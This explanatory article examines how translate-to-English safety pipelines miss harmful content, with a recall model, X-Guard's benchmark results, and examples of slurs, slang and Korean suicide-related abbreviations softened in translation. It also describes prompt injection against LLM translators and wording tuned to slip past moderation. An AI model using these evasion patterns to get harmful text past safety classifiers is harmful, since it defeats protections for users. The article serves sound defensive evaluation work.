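# How Translation Fails in Safety Pipelines That Work Through English

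## How a translate-then-check pipeline works

Companies that run chatbots, social networks and other services with a lot of user text screen it automatically, usually with a safety classifier, a model that labels text as safe or unsafe or gives it a harm score. The best-developed classifiers work in English, and one common way to cover other languages is to translate the text into English before checking it. A safety system that does this is called an English-pivot pipeline. Some of these pipelines also translate the text before answering it.

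Such a system assesses a message only indirectly, by classifying its English translation. Suppose the translator (whatever kind of model produces the English text) renders a threat as a complaint. The classifier correctly gives the complaint a low harm score, and the threat goes through. Testing the classifier on English text would not reveal the problem, because the error is in the translation.

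### One message through the pipeline

Consider an invented case. A user of a chat service writes two lines in Swahili that threaten to burn down a neighbour's shop.

The pipeline first detects the language of a text, a step called language identification, to determine whether and how to translate it. A small model returns a language code, usually with a confidence score. A message of only two lines gives the model little evidence. Code-switching, the mixing of two or more languages in one message, makes the task harder because one code cannot describe a sentence that is half Swahili and half English. Romanized text, in which a language normally written in another script is typed in Latin letters, is also harder to identify. Hindi typed this way lacks its most obvious marker, its script. Interviewees in *Think Outside the Data* (2025), a study of moderation for languages such as Tamil, Swahili,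 Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua, criticised technology companies for poor language detection tools and biased machine translation.

Some products let the customer declare the source language. In Model Armor, a Google Cloud service that screens the prompts and responses of language models, a customer can turn on multi-language detection for a single request and then either declare the language or leave it to automatic detection, according to Google Cloud's *Sanitize prompts and responses*. Until 27 February 2026, the service compared the declared language with the detected one and skipped the check if they differed, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*. It now uses the declared language without running detection. A mismatch therefore no longer cancels the check, but a wrong declaration goes uncorrected into the later steps.

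The pipeline then routes text by language. *X-Guard* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025) describes a guard covering 132 languages that sends English text straight to the classifier and everything else to the translator. Routing can also depend on factors unrelated to language, such as where the customer keeps data. Google Cloud's *Feature availability for templates by region* lists seven regions (Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore, Australia, the United Kingdom and Canada) where Model Armor offers no multi-language detection while the customer keeps data inside the country. The filter for harmful content still runs in the Japanese region, but without the language detection available to customers elsewhere.

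The translator then turns the two Swahili lines into an English string. In the simplest design, the classifier receives only that string, with no doubtful words marked and no alternative readings. A builder can add quality estimation, which scores a translation automatically without a human reference translation, and hold back text that scores badly. Model Armor also has a translation step, since a March 2026 release note lists improvements to "the translation process" for non-English requests, but Google Cloud does not name the target language.

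The English classifier scores the translated string, and a decision rule compares the score with a threshold. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes three settings, ranging from one that flags only near-certain violations to one that flags the slightest indication, and two modes, one that only logs a violation and one that blocks it. Recall is the share of harmful inputs that the system flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both. This is often a poor remedy for a pipeline that misses harm in Swahili. If the English string no longer contains the threat, a more sensitive classifier has little to detect, and the extra false alarms affect all users.

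### Why builders go through English

A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled harmful or harmless, and few such examples exist for most languages. Translating text into English first lets one classifier serve every language the translator covers. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a comparison by researchers at Meta, found that in 13 of 16 languages the best translation pipeline outperformed the best classifier that had not been trained on matching data.

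Commercial products and research systems have tended to start from English. Amazon Web Services added Spanish and French to its guardrail service only in December 2024 (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports additional languages*, 2024). *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a multilingual classifier whose developers generated the full English set of harmful and harmless examples, then translated it.

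HaloGuard also illustrates the main alternative, which is to translate the training data once instead of translating every message. *CREST* (2025) likewise translated its training sets into 13 well-resourced languages, picked from clusters of similar languages, and used the result to train a single classifier for 100 languages. Translation errors can still introduce wrong examples into the training data, but the finished classifier receives the user's message in its original language.

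Pipelines still pivot through English largely because these native multilingual classifiers do not yet work evenly across languages. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, note that two current guard models are reported to cover 17 and 119 languages, with training data that relies heavily on machine-translated English. They tested five open systems, including these two, in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than native speakers at telling harmful messages from harmless look-alikes. Even the more capable systems performed near chance in Arabic and romanized Hindi. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard, the model that covers 119 languages, has an F1 score of 0.84 on one multilingual benchmark and 0.52 on another. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines recall with the share of flags that are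 correct. Some of the drop reflects harder material in the second benchmark, so it measures unevenness in general and not the effect of language alone.

There is also evidence against the pivot. *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (2026) concludes that machine translation strips away context that models need to recognise hateful memes, and calls translation-based pipelines unreliable and counterproductive for moderation. Memes are probably close to the worst case because they are short and allusive and depend on a picture. A plainly worded request for instructions has less context for translation to strip away.

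### Three variants of the design

In the translate-then-classify variant, only the language identifier and the translator receive the original text. The classifier and the decision rule work from the English translation. If the filter screens requests for a chatbot, the chatbot normally receives the original too, so it answers a different text from the one the filter cleared. A harmful request that looks harmless in English passes the filter and reaches the chatbot with its meaning intact.

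The translate-then-judge variant replaces the classifier with a general language model prompted to give a verdict using a rubric. The judge receives only the translation, although it could often process the original directly. Results differ on whether translation helps. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) left replies untranslated because OpenAI's GPT-4o judged them more accurately that way in preliminary experiments. In the Meta comparison, which used the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge, translation helped in most of the languages with little training data. One plausible explanation is that translation helps more when the judge is weaker in the original language.

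*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports a more controlled test. It kept the GPT-4o judge, its five-point rubric and its threshold fixed, and changed only the text, from the original response to an English machine translation. After correction for multiple comparisons, shifts in one direction remained for Igbo and Swahili, all towards more "harmful" labels on the English version. This could mean that translation added apparent harm or that the judge had missed real harm in the originals, and the label changes alone don't show which.

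In the third variant, the system translates the message into English, checks it, has a chatbot answer in English and translates the answer back. The chatbot, like the classifier, works only from the translation. This removes the split described above, because if a request loses its harmful meaning in translation, the chatbot answers the harmless version. But if the last safety check runs on the English answer, no safety component examines the text the user reads, including anything the translator added or distorted on the way back.

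### Two kinds of translator

A dedicated translation model is trained only to translate and does not follow instructions. The best-known example is NLLB-200, which Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues (2022) released at Meta for 202 languages in *No Language Left Behind*, along with a language identification tool for more than 200; mBART is another. Such a model takes the source text and a language code and returns the most probable translation it can find. It translates a command in the text like any other sentence, and it has not been trained to refuse requests. It can still drop a phrase, copy a word it cannot handle, pick the more common sense of a slang term, or produce fluent English with no basis in the source. *No Language Left Behind* warns specifically about toxic content that a model adds in translation, which it describes as infrequent but disproportionately damaging, and it provides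 lists of toxic words in 200 languages to help detect it. Long inputs are also a problem. The Igbo and Swahili test above used NLLB and had to cut responses into pieces of at most 384 tokens (word fragments), and a model that translates one piece at a time cannot use context from the neighbouring pieces.

An LLM translator is a general instruction-following language model that a builder prompts or fine-tunes to translate. The prompt can include guidance that a dedicated translation model cannot accept. HaloGuard's developers, who translated from English, gave their translator a description of each language's formality, loanwords and script. For Hindi, they required Devanagari and ruled out romanized text. This guidance also affects what the classifier learns, since none of the Hindi translated to that specification will be romanized.

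The same flexibility allows two failures that dedicated models mostly avoid. A model with safety training may refuse to translate a text because it looks harmful, which is called a translation refusal. And because the builder's instruction and the user's text arrive in one stream of words, the model may follow part of the text as an instruction instead of translating it, which is called prompt injection. Fine-tuning an LLM on translation makes it somewhat more like a dedicated model, but it is still a model that was first trained to follow instructions.

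### How the errors compound

A harmful message can reach a flag by three routes, and the pipeline's recall is the sum over them:

recall = c·[s·r + (1 − s)·f] + (1 − c)·u

Here c is the share of harmful inputs that the system actually translates, and s is the share of those translated inputs whose harm survives in the English. The classifier's ordinary recall, r, is the rate at which it flags visible harm. Its flag rate is f for text whose harm the translation has removed or weakened, and u for text that arrives untranslated or as a refusal.

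Take invented but unremarkable values: c = 0.90, s = 0.85, r = 0.95, f = 0.10 and u = 0.20. The bracket comes to 0.8075 + 0.015 = 0.8225. Multiplying by 0.90 gives 0.740, and the untranslated remainder adds 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02. Recall is 76%, against 95% for the same classifier on English. For a thousand harmful messages, rounded to whole ones, the routes look like this:

| Route | Messages | Flagged | Missed |
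|---|---|---|---|
| Translated, harm intact | 765 | 727 | 38 |
| Translated, harm lost or weakened | 135 | 13 | 122 |
| Untranslated or refused | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Total | 1,000 | 760 | 240 |

On English text the classifier would miss 50 in a thousand, so misses have nearly quintupled, to 240, with no change to the classifier. A perfect classifier (r = 1) would raise recall only to about 80%, while a translator that never lost harm (s = 1) would raise it to 87.5%. A team that works only on the classifier, where the benchmarks are, can address just 38 of the 240 misses.

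The formula can give misleading results if its inputs are measured on the wrong text. The value of c must come from harmful inputs, because a translator that refuses does so mostly on those, so a test on ordinary messages would put c too high. The value of r should come from translated text, which can be stiffer and odder than the English that classifiers learn from. Because s is an average, a high value may still include a few total losses.

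Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, offer some evidence on that last point from a related problem. They sent harmful prompts in ten languages to 61 configurations of commercial chatbots and isolated the part of each safety gap specific to a given prompt in a given language. Translation quality explained about 1% of the variation in that part, but native speakers confirmed that severe mistranslations lay behind some of the extreme cases. The prompts had been translated from English into the other languages, and the chatbots answered them directly, without a pivot, so the result is not evidence about the size of s. It suggests, however, that an average quality score is a weak guide to which messages will fail.

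A similar calculation applies to harmless text. Suppose the system translates all of it, and the classifier has a false-alarm rate of 2% on English. Suppose also that translation makes 1% of harmless messages look harmful, and the classifier flags 90% of those. The overall false-alarm rate is then 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 90% = 2.88%, or 28,800 false alarms per million harmless messages instead of 20,000. Translation errors that make 1% of harmless messages look harmful therefore increase false alarms by 44%.

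Together, the two effects mean that a smaller share of the flagged messages reviewers see are truly harmful. If there were a thousand harmful messages among the million harmless ones, about one flagged message in 22 would be truly harmful in English. After translation, with the figures above, it would be about one in 39.

### The five failures

Softening is a translation error that removes or weakens the harm visible in the original. It lowers s and is hard to notice from the English alone because the translation often reads naturally.

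Added toxicity is the reverse, when a translation contains harmful or offensive content that the original did not. It has little effect on recall but raises the false-alarm rate, so it harms people who wrote nothing wrong.

Pass-through occurs when non-English text reaches the English classifier wholly or partly untranslated, because language identification mislabeled it as English or the translator copied text it failed to translate. This lowers c, and the outcome then depends on u, which in turn depends on how much of the language the classifier happened to learn in training.

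Translation refusal also lowers c, but the classifier then receives a polite English sentence declining to help. That sentence is likely to score as safe unless the builder catches the refusal and treats it as a warning sign.

The formula fits worst when a prompt injection succeeds and the translator obeys the text. A builder can estimate the rates of the other four failures from a representative sample of ordinary traffic, but not the rate of this one, because an attacker can keep rewording a message until its translation comes out harmless.

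## X-Guard: one guard for 132 languages

X-Guard is a useful case because its developers tested the same classifier on English text and on that text after translation. Upadhayay and Behzadan, at the University of New Haven, released it in April 2025 and describe it as closer to a proof of concept than a product. The classifier was right 97.20% of the time on 500 English texts. They then used Google's translation service to translate those texts into 132 other languages. X-Guard translated them back into English before classifying them, and its accuracy fell to 70.38%.

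### The three modules

The first module detects the language of the text and sends everything except English to the translator. It also checks for one known attack, which places a harmful question between harmless ones and mixes languages. The translator handles such messages one segment at a time.

The translator is a retrained version of mBART-50, a dedicated translation model that originally translated 49 languages into English. Upadhayay and Behzadan retrained it to cover 132 languages, and also because they suspected that its earlier training had included no harmful text. The suspicion is reasonable, and a model trained on few threats or drug recipes may well assign the highest probability to English that is milder than the original.

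Retraining required harmful sentences paired with their English equivalents. The developers generated about 39,000 English responses by giving harmful prompts from two public benchmarks to a language model whose refusals had been removed. They then used Google Cloud Translation to translate the responses into 132 languages, which gave roughly five million pairs. The paper's main text reports using about a million pairs for fine-tuning, but its appendix lists about 3.1 million training examples. That is roughly 7,600 to 23,000 pairs per language, all built from the same English responses.

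The classifier is based on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small general language model. A jury of other models labelled its training data, and a text counted as unsafe when at least two jurors agreed. Training started with supervised fine-tuning on 100,000 labelled texts, followed by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct labels, correct formatting and a written assessment of at least three sentences. The assessment is meant to make each decision transparent, but the reward did not depend on its quality. The assessment also describes only the English translation, so if the translation is wrong, a reviewer may read a sensible account of something the user didn't write.

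The classifier can still flag a harmful message when the translation contains errors. In one of the paper's examples, a Maithili speaker writes that villagers plan to burn down local government offices. The English version is inaccurate, but it keeps the intention to damage a building, and the classifier flags it. A single strong word can be enough to trigger a flag. In an English example, the classifier treats "beach" as a possible meaning of a misspelled insult, but flags the message anyway because it contains the word "bomb". A garbled translation that keeps such a word may therefore be more likely to be flagged than a fluent one that loses it.

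### How the errors divide

The test set had 273 unsafe and 227 safe texts. In English, recall was 96% and the false-alarm rate was about 1%. Across the other languages, recall was 65% and the false-alarm rate was 23%, which means roughly 12,500 missed harmful texts and 6,800 false alarms among 65,086 translated texts. Translation seems to damage the text so badly that the classifier often can't separate safe from unsafe, since softening alone would not raise false alarms like this.

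A crude calculation puts a size on the loss. Suppose each text arrives either intact, so that the classifier does as well as it does on English, or so garbled that it flags harmful and harmless texts at the same rate. The share arriving intact is then the difference between recall and false-alarm rate after translation, divided by the same difference in English:

(0.65 − 0.23) / (0.96 − 0.01) = 0.44

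On those assumptions, 44% of texts survive translation intact, and the classifier flags about 40% of the rest regardless of what they contained. The 44% figure shows how far below its English performance the classifier was working, but it isn't a count of good translations, because real translations fall between the two extremes.

### What the translation scores measure

Upadhayay and Behzadan scored the translator with three standard metrics, each of which compares its output with a reference translation (here, the original English).

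BLEU measures how many of the output's sequences of one to four words also occur in the reference translation, and penalizes output that is too short. It runs from 0 to 100. The chrF metric does something similar with short sequences of characters, so a word with the wrong ending still earns partial credit. Translation edit rate (TER) counts the insertions, deletions, substitutions and moves needed to turn the output into the reference, then divides by the number of words in the reference, so lower is better.

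| | Original languages, before | Original languages, after | Added languages, before | Added languages, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 22.56 | 39.72 | 3.62 | 19.07 |
| chrF | 40.09 | 56.61 | 15.01 | 39.23 |
| TER (%) | 415.64 | 373.30 | 1206.21 | 342.92 |

Retraining clearly helped, but it is harder to say whether the harmful vocabulary was responsible. From the new data, the model also learned Google's way of translating and the style of the one chatbot that wrote the responses, and the test texts came from the same process. A fair way to test the developers' suspicion would be to retrain a second copy of the model on an equal amount of harmless text and compare the two.

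The edit rates are the strangest numbers in the table. Turning a translation into the reference never requires more edits than there are words in the longer text, because replacing a word counts as one edit. An edit rate of 343% therefore means that the output averaged at least 3.4 times the length of the reference. Translation models sometimes repeat a phrase until they hit a length limit, which is the most likely explanation here.

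Runaway output probably affects a minority of texts. If an output is 3.7 times as long as its reference, at most 27% of its words can match, which caps its BLEU score at about 27. But the original languages average nearly 40 on BLEU, with an edit rate of 373%. Both averages are possible if many translations are decent and some are enormously long. That split matters more for a safety system than either average, and a builder could catch many of the runaway translations with little effort by comparing each translation's length with that of its source.

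None of the three metrics gives extra weight to the words that make a text harmful. Suppose the reference is "they will burn the shop tonight unless he pays them", and the translation has "close" instead of "burn". The translation loses the threat of arson, but only one word in ten differs, so the edit rate is 10% and BLEU is about 71, far above X-Guard's average in any group of languages.

### Which languages fail worst

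The appendix lists accuracy by language. Accuracy is highest in English. Hindi is next at 85.0%, twelve points lower, followed by Korean and Turkish at 83.6%.

The lowest scores include those for Meitei, spoken in north-east India (53.8%), Bambara (54.4%), Chichewa (56.0%), Twi (56.1%), Tajik (56.5%), Kurmanji Kurdish (57.4%), Somali (57.5%), Samoan (57.7%) and Hausa (57.9%). A program that labelled every text unsafe would score 54.6% on this test. With about 500 texts per language, chance can move a score by about four points, so none of these nine results is clearly better than that program's.

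All nine are languages that mBART-50 did not originally cover. Upadhayay and Behzadan suggest that they ran into the "curse of multilinguality", the tendency of a model of fixed size to get worse at its languages as it takes on more of them. Their figures support only part of this. The added languages are weaker, with per-language results averaging about 67%, compared with about 76% for the languages mBART already handled. But most of the older languages translated better after retraining, and BLEU fell noticeably in only four of them: Latvian, Lithuanian, Spanish and Kazakh. Thin training data alone could explain why the added languages are weaker.

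Extending the translator to more languages accounts for the smaller part of the gap with English. The original languages are already 21 points below English, and the added ones are another nine points lower.

Swahili, at 72.4%, is well ahead of Hausa, Igbo (60.3%) and Yoruba (59.2%). Swahili was in mBART's original set, but it may simply be easier for machines to translate. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) looked at general language models on seven tasks in African languages. It found translation the hardest, with Swahili notably ahead and Yoruba and Wolof weak.

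The appendix also gives changes in the translation scores for each language, which should be read with caution. Every change in edit rate is a multiple of two-thirds of a percentage point, as it would be if the reference text had 150 words. If each language's score does rest on about 150 words, one sentence whose translation ran on far too long could account for the 145-point rise in Spanish. The average edit rate reported above for the added languages fell by 863 points, but no single one of them shows a fall of more than 328, so the two sets of scores must come from different samples or different calculations. The small sample also predicts little about classification accuracy, which is still under 60% for Yoruba despite a gain of 40 BLEU points.

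### Against a classifier that does not translate

Llama Guard 3 8B, a safety classifier from Meta, classifies text in its original language. It officially supports eight languages, including English, so it is a useful comparison for the other seven. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Language | X-Guard | Llama Guard 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 97.2 | 92.4 |
| German | 82.8 | 79.0 |
| French | 70.4 | 87.2 |
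| Hindi | 85.0 | 72.8 |
| Italian | 73.1 | 80.4 |
| Portuguese | 81.6 | 80.2 |
| Spanish | 70.8 | 80.6 |
| Thai | 81.0 | 75.0 |

X-Guard wins in four of the seven languages and loses in three, and the averages are close, at 77.8% and 79.3%. A pivot can beat a native classifier, as it does in Hindi by twelve points. More surprisingly, X-Guard does worse in French and Spanish than in Khmer or Burmese, although French and Spanish are among the easiest languages to translate into English. A builder who expected translation problems only in languages with little data would not have checked French or Spanish.

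X-Guard's English lead also comes partly from being tested on data similar to its training data. The same kind of model wrote both sets of texts, and the same jury labelled them, so 97.2% is probably higher than the classifier would score on messages from real users.

The developers separately tested mixed-language messages with 100 prompts in the attack layout described above, half safe and half unsafe, built from Nepali, Persian, Maithili, Arabic and Vietnamese. X-Guard classified 83% correctly and Llama Guard 3 8B 62%, a difference too large to put down to chance even with 100 prompts. But Llama Guard officially supports none of the five languages, and X-Guard had a detector built for the layout that every prompt shared. The result shows that translating segment by segment can work when the system detects that it is needed. Ordinary code-switching within a sentence lacks this layout's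 clear boundaries between segments.

Oddly, 83% is better than X-Guard's average of 77.5% for the same five languages on the main test. The mixed prompts are short questions, whereas the main test uses chatbot responses, and short, direct questions are probably easier to translate. If so, the drop to 70% may reflect the kind of text as well as the languages.

### Does the translator cause the gap?

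Upadhayay and Behzadan traced low scores in several languages to specific translation failures, and they list the translator as a limitation of the system because it adds a point of failure. Their design partly supports their explanation. The texts and the classifier stayed the same, so the loss must have occurred somewhere between the English original and the English that reached the classifier.

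However, Google translated each text out of English before X-Guard translated it back. If Google's translation lost the harmful meaning, even a perfect X-Guard translator could not have recovered it. Errors in language detection would also lower the score, and the classifier may have misclassified stiff English translations that preserved the meaning.

Several teams have had to handle errors in translation out of English while building safety tests for African languages. For *AFRIGUARD*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) assembled about 2,000 prompts in each of ten languages, half safe and half unsafe. A language model wrote the prompts in English from local scenarios, and Google translated them in May 2026. Native speakers then marked each translation as good or bad. A translation was bad if it changed the meaning, and the guidelines listed omitted words, added words, and missing or wrong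 diacritics. Reviewers also checked for prompts whose safe or unsafe intent had changed, and the team corrected the faulty ones. They found errors worth repairing in current Google output, but the paper doesn't report how many translations were bad, so there is no error rate to compare with X-Guard's results.

Two related projects took similar precautions. For *UbuntuGuard* (2026), reviewers checked a subset of Google's translations and discarded those that were wrong or incomplete. *TukaBench* (2026) used automatic quality estimation and then human editing, and dropped Google for Yoruba because it did not reliably preserve the diacritics, which can distinguish one Yoruba word from another. X-Guard's translator was trained on Google's Yoruba translations, and Upadhayay and Behzadan describe no comparable review of their five million pairs. A live pipeline also has no native speaker to correct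 a translation before the classifier scores it.

The best evidence here on how often translation fails comes from *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, which had a language model audit 296 harmful requests after translation out of English. The first column of figures gives the percentage of translations that kept both the full meaning and the harmful intent. The second gives the percentage that kept the intent, regardless of other errors. The last gives X-Guard's accuracy on its own test, also as a percentage.

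| Language | Meaning and intent kept | Intent kept | X-Guard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Igbo | 74.0 | 93.6 | 60.3 |
| Swahili | 91.2 | 98.0 | 72.4 |
| Lao | 88.5 | 97.6 | 66.3 |
| Haitian Creole | 96.6 | 100 | 63.5 |

The comparison is loose because the audited translations came from newer OpenAI models, the texts were requests instead of responses, and the auditor was a model. But outward translation lost the harmful intent in at most 6.4% of cases, while X-Guard missed 35% of harmful texts overall. Google's 2025 translations would have to be far worse than the audited ones to explain most of those misses. Haitian Creole is the clearest case. The audit found the intent preserved every time, but X-Guard's accuracy was in the low sixties.

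On X-Guard's own test, Llama Guard classified the French text directly and scored only 5.2 points lower than on English, so Google's translation into French must have kept most of the information a classifier needs. X-Guard scored 26.8 points lower on French than on English, and most of that loss must have come after the text was translated into French.

Translating text back into English need not do this much damage if the translator is good. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) judged chatbot responses in six languages, then translated them all into English with Google and judged them again. Its measure of the drawbacks of safety training in each language changed by at most 0.07, and by almost nothing on average. Individual verdicts were less stable, with a correlation of about 0.8 between the two rounds. All six languages had scored well on automatic quality estimation, so the finding may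 not apply to Bambara or Twi, but it suggests that X-Guard's translator is more to blame than pivoting through English itself.

The evidence shows that X-Guard's translator is the main cause in French and probably the main cause elsewhere. For the weakest languages this remains an inference, because no classifier in the study could work on those texts directly. An experiment could resolve much of this uncertainty by translating the same texts back with Google, running the same classifier, and measuring how many of the 27 lost points are recovered.

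### What real messages would change

The 70% figure could be too low as a forecast for real use because it counts Google's errors in translating from English against X-Guard, and a native speaker's message would not contain those errors. It could also be too high, because X-Guard's translator was trained on Google's output and then tested on more of it. Machine translation tends to be regular, standard in spelling and close to English in structure, and people do not write like that. The test also contains no native slang, because a chatbot wrote every item in English first. Upadhayay and Behzadan acknowledge that their system struggles with slang, idiom and culture-specific harm, so the upward bias could easily be the larger one.

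The AFRIGUARD results help show when a pivot is worth having. Azime and colleagues ran a range of models on the corrected African-language prompts and the English originals. The English score is roughly what a pivot would achieve with a perfect translator, so the difference between the two scores is the most that translation could gain. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a general model, that difference was about 15 points of F1. For one 4-billion-parameter model with extra training on African languages, it was slightly negative, so even a perfect translation would have made its results worse. A 9-billion-parameter model from the same family reached an average F1 of 90.6% on the African-language text without translation.

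Nearly half of the specialised guard models, however, scored 53.1% or lower on the African-language prompts. A builder limited to one of those models has good reason to try translating prompts into English first. Translation would help only if its errors lowered the score by less than working in English raised it. X-Guard's translator lost 27 points, though on a different test.

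## Slurs, slang and drug names that turn harmless in English

A softened translation usually reads well, unlike X-Guard's garbled output. *Is Hate Lost in Translation?* (Chan, Nguyen and Joshi, 2024) gives the example of an Italian post that used a homophobic slur for someone named Sala. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 translated the post as a statement that Sala was a rich man, then correctly classified the English sentence as harmless.

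### How a word loses its harm

Slurs and regional slang are rare in most published text, so a translator may have learned their meanings poorly. If such a word resembles a common one, the translator can give it the common word's meaning. The slur in the Sala post comes from southern Italy and looks like *ricco*, "rich". In another Italian post, GPT-3.5 translated a northern slang word for gay sex, which ends in the ordinary suffix for large things, as "the big bus". In both cases the model seems to have built a meaning from the word's parts, which is a sensible way to handle unfamiliar words but often fails with slang.

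The error can also occur within a single language. *Far Out* (2026), a test of language models on Australian and Indian English, calls it literalisation when a model supplies a literal or standard word where a slang phrase belongs.

Translation can also turn an unfamiliar word into a name. One comment in Chan's English-Tamil data threatened to hit someone with a slipper. GPT-3.5 treated the Tamil for "with a slipper" as a person's name and wrote "I need to talk to Serpala". Translators normally copy names unchanged, so nothing in the English shows that the original contained a threat.

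Translation fails in a similar way on codes and abbreviations. Some Tamil speakers use the number nine as a term for transgender people. A comment that used it to ask whether someone was trans was translated as "you are a 9 out of 10", which turns a taunt into a compliment. A Chinese abbreviation for gay men begins with the character for "man", and GPT-3.5 translated only that part. The resulting phrase, "men who have no shame", is still an insult, but it no longer expresses the hatred of LGBTQIA+ people that the classifier was meant to detect.

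Sometimes a translation keeps the meaning but weakens the insult. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches* (2025) examined Google's English versions of Spanish tweets that a classifier had misclassified. "What shitty people!" had become "What bad people!", and a much stronger insult had become "jerk". The paper's counts of these errors are inconsistent, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is. Lowering the classifier's threshold may partly repair this softening, because some hostility remains in the English, but it can't help when the translation is harmless, as with the rich man and the big bus.

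### Fewer hateful posts caught

Chan and colleagues used existing datasets of 5,000 posts in Italian, 2,011 in Chinese and 6,033 comments mixing English and Tamil, which human annotators had labelled as hateful or not hateful towards LGBTQIA+ people. GPT-3.5 first labelled each post in its original language, without any special training, then translated it into English and labelled the translation. The false-alarm rates below follow from the paper's precision figures and the number of posts in each group.

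| Language | Text classified | Recall (%) | False-alarm rate (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | Original | 89.0 | 72.6 | 0.60 |
| Italian | English translation | 67.8 | 57.4 | 0.54 |
| Chinese | Original | 74.3 | 15.2 | 0.75 |
| Chinese | English translation | 66.0 | 16.5 | 0.68 |
| English-Tamil | Original | 49.8 | 15.1 | 0.36 |
| English-Tamil | English translation | 29.4 | 6.6 | 0.32 |

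In Italian, GPT-3.5 caught 1,787 of the 2,008 hateful posts before translation and 1,362 after it. But it already classified Italian poorly, flagging nearly four in five of all posts. After translation, its flags fell by 24% on hateful posts and by 21% on harmless ones. Perhaps translation removed the same charged words from both groups, since harmless posts can also contain slurs when people quote others or joke about themselves. Or perhaps GPT-3.5 was more likely to flag Italian than English. Human translations would have helped separate these explanations, but the study did not test them.

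The difference between recall and false-alarm rate is a fairer measure of the damage than recall alone, because a classifier cannot raise it by flagging everything. Translation lowered it from 16 points to 10 in Italian, from 59 to 49 in Chinese and from 35 to 23 in English-Tamil. The loss in Italian is much smaller than the 21-point drop in recall suggests.

F1 fell after the English-Tamil comments were translated, and agreement with the human labels probably fell slightly too. Chan and colleagues report that Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, rose from 0.20 to 0.25, and they took this as a sign that translation might help with mixed-language text. However, the recall and precision they report for the original comments imply a kappa of about 0.26. The printed value, 0.1998, is probably a copying error, because it also appears in the English results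 as the gain from further training.

A similar error affects the Chinese results. The paper reports that agreement for Chinese fell by more than half, to 0.2463, which is exactly the English-Tamil value. The other figures in the Chinese row imply a value of about 0.50, down from 0.59.

With translation, GPT-3.5 caught 132 fewer hateful comments in the English-Tamil set but raised 460 fewer false alarms, and its accuracy rose from 81% to 87%. This is weak evidence of improvement, because 89% of the comments were harmless, so a program that flagged nothing would have been 89% accurate. A moderation team with too few reviewers might accept that tradeoff, but a classifier that needed stronger evidence to flag a comment might achieve much the same result without translation.

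Chan and colleagues also trained GPT-3.5 on part of each dataset and tested it on a fifth that it had not seen. One version learned from the original posts and another from the translations. Training raised F1 for both, but the version that worked from translations stayed behind in every language:

| Language | F1 after training, original | F1 after training, translation |
|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.84 | 0.74 |
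| Chinese | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| English-Tamil | 0.54 | 0.40 |

In Italian and English-Tamil, the gap was wider after training than before. A classifier can learn that some odd English phrases tend to come from hateful posts, but it cannot recover a word that the translator has removed. Builders therefore can't rely on retraining the classifier to fix the problem of softened translations.

The worked examples are not conclusive. Native speakers picked out nine misclassified posts with translation errors, seven misses and two false alarms, but the paper does not report how many misses overall involved such an error. In some of the seven, a correct translation might not have helped. For example, the threat with a slipper doesn't mention anyone's sexuality or gender, even in the human version. The Tamil comments came from YouTube, so the label may have depended on the video or the surrounding comments,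 which the classifier did not receive.

### Coded posts about suicide

*Harmful Suicide Content Detection* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found a sharper loss with Korean posts, where much of the harm lay in abbreviations and drug names. Medical experts sorted 452 posts into five grades. The most serious was illegal content, which encourages or assists suicide, followed by content that is legal but clearly harmful. The team then used GPT-4 to translate the posts into English to test models that worked poorly in Korean.

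GPT-4 rated the translations at about 79 out of 100 on average, in the range for text that keeps most of its meaning. But team members who checked the 55 illegal and 56 harmful posts in the test set found 12 wrongly translated abbreviations, 15 wrong substance names and three slang errors. In two other cases, the translator refused the text. If no post contained more than one of the 30 errors, 27% of these most serious posts had lost something important.

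Korean writers can shorten a phrase to the first consonant of each syllable, and the same few consonants may fit many phrases. People who post about suicide use these abbreviations to get past moderation. GPT-4 replaced one with an everyday phrase, turning a search for someone to join a suicide pact into a search for someone who could do "delivery and sales". In another post, a term for a form of self-harm became "blood donation".

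Errors with drug names were less dramatic but more common. One advertisement named a prescription sedative, with the name altered to avoid detection, and the English translation called it a "sleeping pill". The description was accurate, but the post counted as illegal because it offered that specific drug for sale, and the translation omitted the name the classifier needed.

The high average is weak reassurance, especially as GPT-4 was scoring its own translations. A model that does not recognise an abbreviation when translating it is unlikely to recognise it when checking the result. Using a different model to estimate quality would help only if that model recognised the abbreviation.

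The team then compared classification in Korean with classification of the English translations, without giving the classifiers any worked examples.

| Classifier and measure | Korean | English translation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, recall on illegal posts | 62% | 32% |
| GPT-3.5, recall on illegal posts | 59% | 13% |
| GPT-4, F1 for illegal or harmful posts | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| GPT-3.5, F1 for illegal or harmful posts | 0.59 | 0.57 |

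With only 55 illegal posts, each one accounts for nearly two percentage points, but a fall from about 32 posts to seven is far too large to be chance. Most of the posts that GPT-3.5 no longer recognised as illegal were still not rated harmless. Its recall for the two serious grades together fell only from 86.8% to 85.9%, so it seems to have downgraded many illegal posts to "harmful". In the moderation scheme that Park and colleagues propose, a moderator reports illegal posts to both the police and the website, but harmful ones only to the website, so softening would often have led to a weaker response.

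A model can also miss coded language in the original text, and translation adds a second chance for the same failure. When the team examined its best classifier's mistakes, apparently on the Korean text, it found nine illegal posts that the model had graded one level too low because it did not recognise an abbreviated drug name.

### Do newer translators still soften?

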